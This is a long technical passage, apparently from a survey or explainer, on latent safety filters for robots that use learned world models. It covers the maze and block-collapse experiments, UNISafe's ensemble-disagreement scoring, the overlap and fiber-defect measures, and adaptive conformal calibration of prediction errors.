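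The frozen filter's balanced accuracy of 84% also doesn't show that it can't detect the block, but the scene pairs do. The filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. In a test on the 600 hazardous scenes alone, it would have appeared to catch 81% of the hazards, but it refused exactly the same actions when they were safe.

Medical researchers call this kind of problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that detected 98.1% of hip fractures on X-rays but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the cases. The paper also evaluates a classifier for collapsed lungs by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.94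 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those without one. The untreated patients were in more danger, but 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflected the treated cases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such subgroups: label them in advance, have an expert look for patterns in the errors, or let an algorithm cluster the cases and compare error rates between clusters. Mootz and colleagues could label block hazards in advance because a simulator can replay an action without the block. Automatic discovery is attractive when nobody has labels for the subgroups, and *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) compares one such method with the usual practice of splitting patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex. But clustering the frozen latent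 states would not have worked in the maze, because those states had lost the feature that defines the subgroup. When Mootz and colleagues grouped them into 100 clusters, both scenes of every pair fell into the same cluster.

### Why a better probe could not repair the frozen design

The frozen encoder encodes the two scenes of a pair almost identically. The median distance between their encodings is about 0.001% of the median distance between hazardous scenes from different pairs, compared with 1.1% for the joint encoder and 88% for the separate encoder. The danger scores that the frozen filter's probe gave the two scenes never differed by more than 0.00016.

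The proof mentioned earlier, that no filter can tell apart two situations with identical latent states, also covers value functions and monitors of the world model's prediction error. The latent states here differ very slightly, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. But a probe would have to magnify a difference about 80,000 times smaller than the ordinary variation between scenes, and a little camera noise would probably hide it. Changing the threshold wouldn't help either, because the probe's answers for both scenes would change together.

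The loss probably results from how the world model was trained. Mootz and colleagues took the model and the maze from Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*. The encoder learns from two tasks: predicting the next latent state, and inferring the agent's actions from the latent states before and after them. Toso and colleagues added the second task because an encoder trained only on prediction can discard information that a controller needs to stabilize an unstable system. They proved for linear systems that if the actions can be recovered exactly from the latent states, the encoder must keep every direction of the state that actions can change within the prediction horizon. No action moves the block, so the proof does not guarantee that the encoder keeps information about it.

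Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, observed the same selectivity with a similar training method. In a toy world with one dot controlled by the agent and another moving at random, the encoder kept information about the controlled dot but not the other. In a task where the agent pushes a block around, a linear probe recovered the block's position with an R² of 0.946. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that the method may discard information that other tasks need, but they consider this "a feature rather than a bug". The comparison with the maze is imperfect because the maze's stationary block is easier to predict than a randomly moving dot. The block also affects the ball's motion when they collide, but apparently collisions were too rare, or mattered too little to the training loss, for the encoder to keep information about the block.

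The separate encoder's success shows that the images contained the information. It is less clear why the joint encoder, which had the same images and labels, learned so little about the block. The separate encoder had a different architecture and also had to predict how long the ball could keep moving safely before braking. Mootz and colleagues trained the frozen and joint encoders only once each, and the separate encoder three times. The experiment therefore doesn't show that separation itself made the difference.

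Evidence from other tasks suggests that safety training should involve the encoder in some way. Tabbara and colleagues compared filters built on fixed vision models with filters whose vision models kept learning during safety training. The additional learning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons, but it made some filters too cautious. In a driving task, one filter's success rate fell from 86% to 32%. The additional learning also changed the latent states, so the existing transition model no longer worked with them. A separate encoder avoids this problem because it leaves the planner's world model unchanged.

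### Overlap: how many safe actions a latent state forces a filter to refuse

As with the full and empty rice bottles, a filter that can't distinguish hazards from safe actions has to block both. Mootz and colleagues use a measure they call overlap to estimate how many safe actions this affects. Two logged transitions almost never have exactly the same latent state and action, so the researchers group similar transitions into 900 cells by dividing the latent states into 100 clusters and the actions into 9 bins. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

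Suppose there are three cells:

| | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 8 | 0 |
| Cell B | 5 | 1 |
| Cell C | 7 | 4 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, and 12 of the 20 safe transitions lie in them, so the overlap is 12/20 = 0.6.

Overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter must refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard. Suppose cell j contains a_j safe transitions and b_j logged hazards. The filter must refuse every cell where b_j is at least 1, including the safe transitions in it. Refusing only those cells is enough, so the minimum number of safe transitions refused is the sum of a_j over those cells. Dividing that sum by the total number of safe transitions gives the overlap.

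The result applies only to filters that accept no hazards. In the example, a filter that accepted cell B would miss one hazard in five but would refuse only 7 of the 20 safe transitions.

In the maze, the overlap was 0.96 to 0.97 for the frozen latent state, 0.94 to 0.96 for the joint one and 0.44 to 0.46 for the separate one. These values depend heavily on cell size. With 96,000 training transitions and 900 cells, an average cell holds more than 100 transitions, and a single hazardous transition makes all the safe ones in its cell count as overlapping. When Mootz and colleagues doubled the number of clusters, the overlap fell to about 0.85 for the frozen latent state and 0.37 for the separate one. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. Overlap can therefore rank encoders at the same resolution and on the same data, but a single value means little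 by itself.

It also does not limit the filters that Mootz and colleagues tested, because their probes can accept some actions in a cell and refuse others. The frozen filter refused 30% of safe actions, far below its overlap of 96%, and accepted a few hazards.

The refusal rates depend on more than whether the latent state contains the block. Mootz and colleagues also gave the same type of classifier the simulator's true state, including the block's position. At the 2% level, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, only slightly fewer than the frozen filter and more than the separate one, which refused 16.1%. So the separate encoder's advantage must come partly from putting the information in a form that a small classifier can use. The advantage disappears at looser targets. With a permitted miss rate of 20%, all three filters refused about 4% of safe actions.

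### The fiber defect

Overlap is a practical substitute for the fiber defect, which Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) introduced in *Latent Safety Filters*. A fiber is the set of all physical states that an encoder maps to the same latent state. Let h(x) measure how safe a physical state x is, with negative values for unsafe states, and choose a reference state x_z on each fiber. The fiber defect is

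D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all reachable states x with latent state z.

It measures how far true safety can fall below the reference value while the latent state stays the same. If φ(z) is a safety value computed from the latent state, and it never exceeds the true safety of the reference state, then

h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z) ≥ φ(z) − D(z).

Anyone who relies on φ therefore has to subtract D as a margin. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already derived a separate margin for errors in the predicted motion of the latent state.

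Suppose the state has two coordinates, the encoder keeps only x₁, and true safety is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂. At x₁ = 0.5, the latent safety value φ = 1 − x₁ is 0.5. If x₂ can reach 0.8 and the reference state has x₂ = 0, then D is 0.4, and true safety may be as low as 0.1. If x₂ can grow without limit, D is infinite and no function of the latent state can guarantee safety. In both cases, the world model may predict x₁ perfectly, so its prediction error can't be used to detect the problem.

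The accompanying experiment used a cart that balances a pole and must stay on its track. Mootz and colleagues trained 30 ordinary encoders and 30 with an added requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the latent state. The requirement reduced the median estimated fiber defect from 0.803 to 0.032, but not the world model's prediction error, which was if anything slightly higher. After both margins were subtracted, 29 of the 30 encoders with the requirement still had some region that counted as safe under the estimated bound, while none of the ordinary ones did. Yet 59 of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track, so the defect affected what the bound could establish but had little to do with how the carts behaved in these runs.

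Computing the defect requires the true physical state, a numerical safety function and knowledge of which states are reachable. A robot that works from images normally has none of these. Even the cart experiment, which had the true states, only estimated the defect from samples. Using yes-or-no labels as the safety function doesn't help, because the defect then becomes 1 as soon as a single fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe state, so nearly every encoder would get the same score. Computing overlap requires only logged transitions with labels, and it counts how many safe transitions are affected.

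### Running the planner

Finally, Mootz and colleagues let the planner steer the ball with each filter in place. They ran 150 episodes per filter, using the same starts, goals and block positions for every filter. The block left the goal reachable in 109 of the 150. The first two columns below cover only those 109 episodes, while the contact columns cover all 150. An episode counts as stopped if the ball neither reached the goal nor touched anything within 60 actions.

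| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Frozen | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Joint | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer contacts. But 6% of its episodes (nine) ended against a wall, compared with 1% (one or two) for the frozen filter. Counting both kinds of contact, the separate filter had the highest rate of the three filters, at 7%, although it did best on the scene pairs. This is plausibly because the other two filters stopped the ball in most episodes, which left it fewer chances to hit anything. The pairs also tested only whether a filter detects the block, not whether it detects walls.

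This result is compatible with the 2% bound. The bound applies to each hazardous proposal separately, and an episode can contain several. More importantly, Mootz and colleagues stress that the bound covers the random actions in the log, and they leave extending it to a planner's proposals for future work. In the maze, the planner holds one push for all five steps, while a logged action consists of five random pushes. If those pushes were independent, they would partly cancel out, and few logged actions would accelerate the ball as hard as the planner's do.

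A designer could calibrate on the planner's own proposals, but a new threshold changes when the ball brakes, and therefore which states it reaches next. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe a similar problem for a self-driving car, whose safety margin depends on how pedestrians behave, while pedestrians react to how the car drives. They recalibrate after every change of policy and add a margin that grows with the size of the change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise adds an offset before applying one policy's threshold to the next. The 2025 method requires a starting policy already known to be safe and a limit on how strongly a change in the robot's actions can alter what happens around it. Such a limit is hard to find in the maze, because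 a slightly harder push can make the ball hit the block instead of stopping short of it.

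## Toppling blocks: failures that the training data never showed

In the maze, the encoder lost the block's position, but the data did include collisions with the block. Often the data contain no examples of some kind of failure. A Jenga tower, for instance, can collapse in far more ways than anyone will record. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows that when a failure is missing from the data, a world model may predict a safe outcome for a dangerous action. The probe classifies that predicted outcome correctly, and the robot fails anyway. The paper's method, UNISafe, estimates how uncertain each prediction is and treats very uncertain steps as failures.

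### A car that jumps to safety

The simplest example is a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. It has to avoid a gray circle and a purple rectangle, but it never enters the rectangle in the world model's training data. When Seo and colleagues had the model predict the result of steering into the rectangle, the predicted car reached it and then suddenly appeared in a safe place elsewhere.

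The probe then receives the latent state of a safely placed car and outputs "safe". A perfect probe would give the same output, because "safe" is correct for that latent state and the error is in the transition model.

The false jump also distorts the value function V, which assumes that the robot will take the best available action. A car heading for the gray circle can seem to escape by turning into the purple rectangle, because the model predicts that the car will end up somewhere safe. Missing data about one hazard can therefore weaken the filter's protection against another that the data do cover.

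### Optimization against a probe

A planner that keeps proposing plans until one passes is in effect searching for unsafe plans that the probe misses. Suppose it considers 1,000 unsafe plans, and the probe has an independent 1% chance of classifying each one as safe. On average, ten will pass. The probability that the probe rejects all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so the probability that at least one passes is above 99.99%.

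Independence is a strong assumption, because a planner's candidates often resemble each other. If all 1,000 plans shared a weakness, they would pass or fail together, and the chance that any passed would be only 1%. But most planners look for new candidates near the ones that scored well, which can lead them to the probe's errors faster than independent draws would.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in goal-reaching planners. These planners have no safety probe, but they select plans by a score computed from the world model's predictions, so the same problem arises. In one task, an agent has to pass through a door in a wall. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats.

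The planner's current plan solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. Tian and colleagues also compared the predicted and true costs of candidate plans. On average, 85% of the predicted difference between two plans carried over to their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20, so by then the planner was selecting plans mostly on the model's errors.

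Some planners were affected less badly. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

Other researchers have described the same mechanism. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), optimized action sequences led the world model into latent regions that were rare or absent in its training data, where its errors were large. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) adds that a planner can concentrate on errors that are rare in the data, which would barely affect an average over held-out data. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner for a simulated robot arm, trained inside a fixed world model, used grasps that missed the cube because the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway.

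The most direct test for safety itself comes from Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*. They let an optimizer choose a simulated car's action and slightly alter the world model's predictions to make the car look as safe as possible. When they penalized predicted states unlike the training data, the resulting value function misclassified 6% of unsafe states as safe. Without that penalty, the share rose to 32%, because the optimizer found implausible latent states in which the car avoided failure.

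### Why the predicted state can look familiar

That penalty worked because the optimizer altered the predictions directly and could push them away from anything in the data. When the error comes from the world model itself, the predicted state may look normal. For example, the jumping car's predicted state looks normal because the data contain many cars in safe places.

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes how an encoder and decoder trained on a limited set of scenes tend to replace an unfamiliar scene with the closest familiar one. This can happen before the model predicts its first step, and the transition model then continues from the wrong scene.

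Tian and colleagues found similar results in their failed plans. In the wall task, the predicted end state of every failed plan but one was as close to the training data as a real image would be. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, the same was true of 95% of failed plans. They also found that distance from the training data was no better than guessing at separating failed plans from successful ones. It scored 0.47 in the wall task and 0.46 in the cube task, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

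### How UNISafe measures disagreement

UNISafe therefore examines the whole transition (the current latent state and the proposed action). The car near the rectangle and the car in a safe place may both resemble states in the training data, but the data contain no example of steering into the rectangle.

Seo and colleagues train the world model and freeze it. They then train an ensemble of small networks on the same recordings, with ten networks for the car and five for the robot tasks. Each network predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the next latent state. The networks start from different random weights. Training makes their predictions similar where data are plentiful, but the predictions may differ where there are no data.

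To measure their disagreement, Seo and colleagues use the Jensen-Rényi divergence:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution), with H(p) = −log ∫ p(x)² dx

H is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of all the networks' predictions pooled together. The second is the average spread of each network's own prediction, which reflects noise in the outcome. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

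With two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ, and whose means are a distance d apart, the formula becomes

u = log 2 − log(1 + exp(−d²/4σ²)).

If d is 4 and σ is 1, the two networks make confident but conflicting predictions, so u is about 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69. If d is 4 and σ is also 4, the two distributions largely overlap and u is only 0.12. The variance of the two means is the same in both cases, so a method that uses only that variance would not distinguish noise from a lack of knowledge.

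Next, Seo and colleagues set a threshold ε, above which a transition counts as unfamiliar, by conformal calibration on trajectories from the same source as the training data. For the car, they take 500 such trajectories and find, for each one, the level of disagreement that only 5% of its transitions exceed. They use the 476th smallest of these 500 levels as the threshold. A stricter version, based on the highest disagreement in each trajectory, gave thresholds so high that too many unfamiliar transitions passed.

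Finally, they replace the probe's output l(z) with

l̃(z, u) = min { l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. When u is above ε, the second term is negative, so the step counts as a failure whatever the probe outputs. They then compute the value function from l̃ in the usual way. In the example of the jumping car, the step into the rectangle should produce high disagreement and so count as a failure. The safe state predicted afterward cannot cancel it, because V is the lowest value along the whole path. The filter can thus steer away before the car reaches the unfamiliar region.

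If even the fallback action exceeds the threshold, the robot can halt and wait for a person. In the Jenga task described below, changing the color of the target block did not trigger a halt, but images that differed greatly from the training data did.

### Results with the simulated car

In one test, the car had to stay out of two strips at the edges of its area, and the 1,000 training trajectories never entered them. Seo and colleagues knew the car's exact dynamics, so they could compute which states were truly unsafe and compare several ways of detecting unfamiliar transitions. The paper treats "safe" as the positive class, so its true-negative rate is the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as unsafe.

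| Measure of unfamiliarity | Unsafe states recognized | Safe states recognized | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the latent state alone | 56% | 99% | 64% |
| Density of latent state and action | 88% | 98% | 77% |
| Variance of the predicted means | 97% | 89% | 94% |
| Jensen-Rényi divergence (UNISafe) | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The density estimates measure how common a latent state, or a latent state paired with an action, is in the training data. Checking the latent state alone missed 44% of unsafe states, as expected if the world model turns unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking predictions. Checking the action as well reduced the misses to 12%, and UNISafe missed 5%. The simple variance caught slightly more unsafe states than UNISafe but rejected more safe ones.

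The result depends heavily on the threshold. Raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that UNISafe recognized from 95% to about 44%. For ten networks, the formula's maximum disagreement is log 10, or about 2.3, so the increase was roughly an eighth of the possible range.

In a second test, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle in the center. The data came from 1,000 careful trajectories that never entered an unsafe state and 50 random ones, some of which did. The ordinary filter's false-safe rate was 30%, compared with 5% for UNISafe. Yet when each filter's fallback policy drove the car from about 10,000 safe starting states, the ordinary filter avoided the obstacle 98% of the time and UNISafe 97%. Most starts were easy, so these averages hid a difference that appeared only in a subset of 181 difficult starts, where the car was pointing toward the obstacle. From those starts,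 the ordinary filter kept the car safe 63% of the time and UNISafe 82%.

Seo and colleagues then varied the number of random trajectories:

| Random trajectories added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure states in the data | 0% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Accuracy of the probe | 82% | 90% | 91% | 89% | 96% | 97% |
| Balanced accuracy, ordinary filter | 50% | 79% | 84% | 75% | 97% | 97% |
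| Balanced accuracy, UNISafe | 84% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

Without random trajectories, the data contain no failures, so a probe that always outputs "safe" would score 100% on held-out data from the same source. The ordinary filter's balanced accuracy in this case was 50%, no better than guessing. The 82% in the table is close to what "always safe" would score over the car's whole area, because the obstacle covers about a fifth of it. UNISafe reached 84% without seeing any failures, but its advantage disappeared once the data covered the obstacle well.

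In the test with the central obstacle, UNISafe also used information that a real robot wouldn't have. The car could escape by driving out of the area shown in the images, which was safe but unfamiliar. To keep the filter from treating this as a failure, Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside that area.

### Plucking a block from a stack

In the next test, a simulated robot arm had to pull out the middle block of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The policy that the filter would later supervise produced the 3,000 training trajectories, some safe and some unsafe. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

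| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary filter and completed the task slightly more often, by overriding about five times as many actions. The version based on the variance of the means had the fewest failures, but its two-point lead over UNISafe could easily be chance with 1,000 runs each. The difference in unfinished runs is much clearer, since this version left 28% of its runs unfinished. A filter that prevents failures by stopping the task may be acceptable in some settings, but its failure rate should always appear next to its rate of unfinished tasks.

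In those runs, the filter guarded the policy that had supplied its data. Seo and colleagues also tested it under a real policy shift, by having it guard a policy trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. This policy failed in 44% of runs without a filter and 51% with the ordinary filter, so a filter that had helped the original policy appeared to make the new one less safe. With UNISafe, failures fell to 15%, but 28% of runs were unfinished, compared with 4% without a filter.

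A policy trained inside the world model without a filter, with a multiple of the disagreement subtracted from its reward to discourage uncertainty, failed in 63% of runs. Under this penalty, the policy can still accept an uncertain step if the predicted reward is large enough, and that prediction may be wrong. With UNISafe added, the same policy failed in 26% of runs and left 33% unfinished.

### Replaying failed Jenga games

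In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The data consisted of 720 trajectories: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that never touched the tower. Seo and colleagues then replayed the actions from 50 trajectories in which the tower had collapsed, this time with a filter in place.

The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe. The ordinary filter overrode 8% of actions and UNISafe 19%. Seo and colleagues had already made the ordinary filter more cautious than usual by raising its intervention threshold from 0.05 to 0.2 to compensate for its inflated safety values. With 50 replays per filter, UNISafe's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but the gap between the filters is far too large to be chance.

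The replays contained only action sequences that had led to a collapse, so they don't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good move. In a separate demonstration, a person steering the arm could still tilt and remove blocks with UNISafe running. This suggests that UNISafe was not too restrictive, but Seo and colleagues give no success rate. If some of the 50 replayed failures were also among the 90 in the training data, the test was easier than one using only new collapses. All the trajectories also used the same arrangement of blocks, apart from small variations in their positions.

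### What the calibration guarantees

The guarantee concerns false alarms on familiar data. For Jenga, Seo and colleagues used 30 calibration trajectories and a rate of 10%. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, there is at least a 90% chance that no more than 10% of its transitions exceed the threshold. But with only 30 trajectories, about one calibration in twenty would set a threshold at which more than 19% of familiar trajectories exceed that 10% limit.

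The calibration guarantees nothing about unfamiliar danger, because the calibration set contains no examples of it. If Seo and colleagues had replaced the disagreement score with a random number, the same procedure would have given the same guarantee, but the filter would have flagged dangerous transitions no more often than familiar ones. Seo and Bajcsy state in their later paper that the ability to reject unfamiliar states depends on the learned score. The evidence that UNISafe detects unfamiliar danger comes from the experiments.

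Seo and colleagues also argue that a transition above the threshold can be reliably classified as unfamiliar, since such high values are rare in familiar data. This doesn't follow if unfamiliar transitions are even rarer. Suppose that 1 transition in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that the filter flags all of these along with 5% of familiar transitions. Then only about 1 in 51 flagged transitions is unfamiliar.

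A guarantee about detection requires examples of what the filter has to detect. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify a failure with an image, and calibrates its filter on pairs of latent states labeled as similar or not. This calibration bounds how often the similarity measure misses a failure of the kind in the labeled pairs. The bound does not cover failures that nobody has thought of, because there are no pairs to label for them.

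The networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction because they learn from the same data. *When World Models Lie* discusses this problem for world models with wrong dynamics. In the wall task, the recorded positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images. When Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five predictors, success rose from 39% to 61%. It reached 76% when they instead used a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states and penalized plans whose actions didn't match.

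Finally, an action can be familiar and still have an unpredictable outcome. UNISafe excludes this kind of noise from its score by design, and its value function uses the expected outcome rather than the worst plausible one. Seo and Bajcsy studied this problem with a simulated robot arm that slides one block onto another without being able to observe the moving block's weight and friction, which vary. With a filter that used the expected outcome, the arm failed 54% of the time, the same as with no filter. Using the worst outcome within a calibrated range instead reduced the failure rate to 19%.

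## A slippery road: when the world model's predictions are wrong

UNISafe checks for actions that the training data do not cover. A world model can also fail in situations the data cover well if the environment has changed since data collection. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tests this with a simulated car that speeds up on a slippery patch. UNISafe, ACoFi (an adaptive filter) and an ordinary latent safety filter all let the car crash. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with the next observation and becomes more cautious as the error grows.

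### A car that travels too far

The world model learned from 1,500 drives without a slippery patch. Cao and Bansal then added a patch on which the car moves 1.5 times as fast, so it travels farther in each time step than the model predicts.

The probe l(z) can still be right, because a car that touches an obstacle is in a failure state at any speed, but the value function V is wrong because it is based on the old speed. Suppose a car covers one meter per time step and needs three steps to turn away from an obstacle, so it can escape from anywhere more than three meters away. At 1.5 times the speed, it needs 4.5 meters. A car four meters away will then crash whatever it does, but V still classifies its state as safe.

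The reweighting formula from the first section does not cover this error because it assumes that only the frequency of each state changes. Here the correct value of V changes for the same state, and no held-out data from the old road could reveal that change.

### Why the other filters did not react

UNISafe's disagreement score does not depend on what happens after the action. The networks in the ensemble were all trained on drives at normal speed, so their predictions were similar and wrong in the same way. Cao and Bansal computed the score across positions and headings and found it low everywhere, with no noticeable difference between the patch and the rest of the road. During the test drive, the score stayed below the threshold until the collision.

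ACoFi, which Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, introduced, does use new observations. It relies on a critic Q(z, a), a network that estimates how safe the future will be if the robot takes action a in latent state z. After the action, the filter encodes the new observation as z′ and computes a second estimate,

R = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min { l(z), V(z′) }

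where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The score is max{Q − R, 0}, the amount by which the critic was too optimistic. High scores raise the threshold that later actions have to pass.

On the slippery patch, this score stayed at zero for several steps. Q and V were both trained inside the same world model, so its error about speed affects both. Suppose Q is 0.50 before a step. The car lands farther along than predicted, but V at the new position is 0.52, because V is computed as if the car could still turn as sharply as before. If l(z) is above 0.52, R is at least 0.52 and the score is zero, even if the car is already going too fast to escape.

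Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, at most a chosen share of steps will violate the safety margin. They call this a soft guarantee because the margin applies to the learned value. They argue that it helps in practice if errors in the learned value correlate with changes in true safety. Their tests partly support this, since ACoFi had fewer violations than a fixed threshold in two simulated navigation tasks, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The assumed correlation does not hold on the slippery patch.

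### Disagreement over many predicted steps

Disagreement can be misleading even when the environment has not changed. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied Dreamer-style world models on four simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole and running on two legs. They trained five models per task, each with an ensemble of five networks to measure disagreement. Each model then predicted 50 steps ahead without new images, and they ran the same actions in the simulator to see where the body really went.

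From familiar starting states, the error in the predicted body positions grew while disagreement between the networks stayed low and flat. From unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the same level, although the predicted positions were still wrong. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions drift toward regions of latent space that the training data cover well. The networks agree in those regions even though the real body is in a different state. The models also predicted too much reward, apparently because the well-covered regions mostly corresponded to successful behavior.

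A fall in disagreement several steps into a prediction is therefore not reassuring. UNISafe is partly protected because it counts the whole path as a failure if even one early step has high disagreement. That doesn't help with familiar starts, where disagreement never rises.

The evidence for the attractor is mostly visual, drawn from two-dimensional maps of the predicted paths. Berger and colleagues describe the attractor as an observation rather than a definitive finding. The mismatch between disagreement and error is better supported, with 500 predicted paths per setting.

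*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports more favorable results. In one family of five models, the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when they were random. In two other families, tested over a range of situations, the correlation was 0.78 and 0.42. Adding a measure of distance from the training data made the ranking slightly worse in both. Disagreement is a reasonable default for ranking predictions by reliability, but it can stop working far from the training data, where it is most important for a safety filter.

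### Using the observed error

A robot that receives a new image at every step can check its last prediction against that image. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) traces the use of prediction errors for detecting a changed environment back to 2006. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) applies the idea to latent states by measuring how much the new image changes the model's predicted state. These methods use the error to raise an alarm, while Cao and Bansal use it to decide how cautious the filter should be.

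At time t, the world model has already predicted a latent state ẑ_t. The encoder uses the new image to infer the latent state z_t, and the filter computes the distance between the two,

e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖.

From the errors so far, the filter sets a radius q. It then predicts the result of the controller's next action and searches all latent states within that radius of the prediction for the one with the lowest V:

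V̄ = min { V(z) : ‖z − ẑ_{t+1}‖ ≤ min(q, q_max) }.

The filter uses V̄ in place of V to decide whether to intervene. When the predictions are accurate, the radius is small and V̄ is close to V. The cap q_max limits the radius because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to physically possible states. Until the filter has collected some errors, it sets the radius to q_max, so it starts at its most cautious.

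When the car entered the slippery patch, the error rose sharply, the radius grew and V̄ fell. The fallback policy then took over in time to steer around the obstacle. This was one illustrative drive, so it doesn't show how often the method would succeed.

Even a search radius that always contains the true next state would not guarantee safety, because V can be wrong about that state too. For example, V is wrong about the car four meters from the obstacle, so the search triggers an intervention there only if it extends to states less than three meters away, which V correctly classifies as hopeless. Larger prediction errors extend the search, but not necessarily far enough.

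The error signal can also miss problems. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) proves that passive monitoring cannot detect a change in a part of the system that the robot's current behavior never exercises. A car's prediction errors look normal until it reaches the slippery patch, and by then it may be too late. The comparison between prediction and observation also covers only what the encoder keeps. In the maze, the encoder had lost the block, so a prediction could match the observation almost perfectly wherever the block was.

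False alarms are also possible. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that prediction errors tend to rise near contacts and toward the end of an episode even when nothing is wrong. Comparing late errors with early ones can therefore indicate a fault where there is none.

### How the radius adapts

Cao and Bansal set the radius by adaptive conformal inference, a method from Gibbs and Candès's *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Ordinary conformal calibration relies on exchangeability and fixes a threshold in advance, while the adaptive version keeps adjusting the threshold according to how often it has failed.

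Let α be the share of steps on which the error may exceed the radius. Cao and Bansal chose 0.2. The filter maintains a working value α_t, which starts at α, and sets the radius q_t so that about a share 1 − α_t of the past errors fall within it. After each step it updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and λ is the step size. With λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which enlarges the next radius, and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss.

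The guarantee follows from the fact that α_t cannot drift far. If it falls to zero or below, the method makes the radius infinite, so a miss is impossible and α_t rises again. If it reaches 1, every step counts as a miss and α_t falls. It therefore always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Adding up all the updates gives

α_{T+1} = α + λ × (αT − number of misses in T steps)

and since α_{T+1} is confined to that range,

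| share of misses − α | ≤ (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (λT).

The result holds without any assumption about the data, so it applies on a slippery road as well as a dry one. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.85/(0.05T), or 17/T. After 100 steps, the bound guarantees only that the share of misses is within 0.17 of the target, so it could be as high as 37%. At 15 steps per second, the rate in Cao and Bansal's hardware tests, 100 steps take less than seven seconds. Guaranteeing a share within one percentage point of the target takes 1,700 steps, or almost two minutes.

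That guarantee is weak for a short episode. Gibbs and Candès developed the method for long series and tested it on years of daily stock prices. A larger step size would tighten the bound but make the radius fluctuate more.

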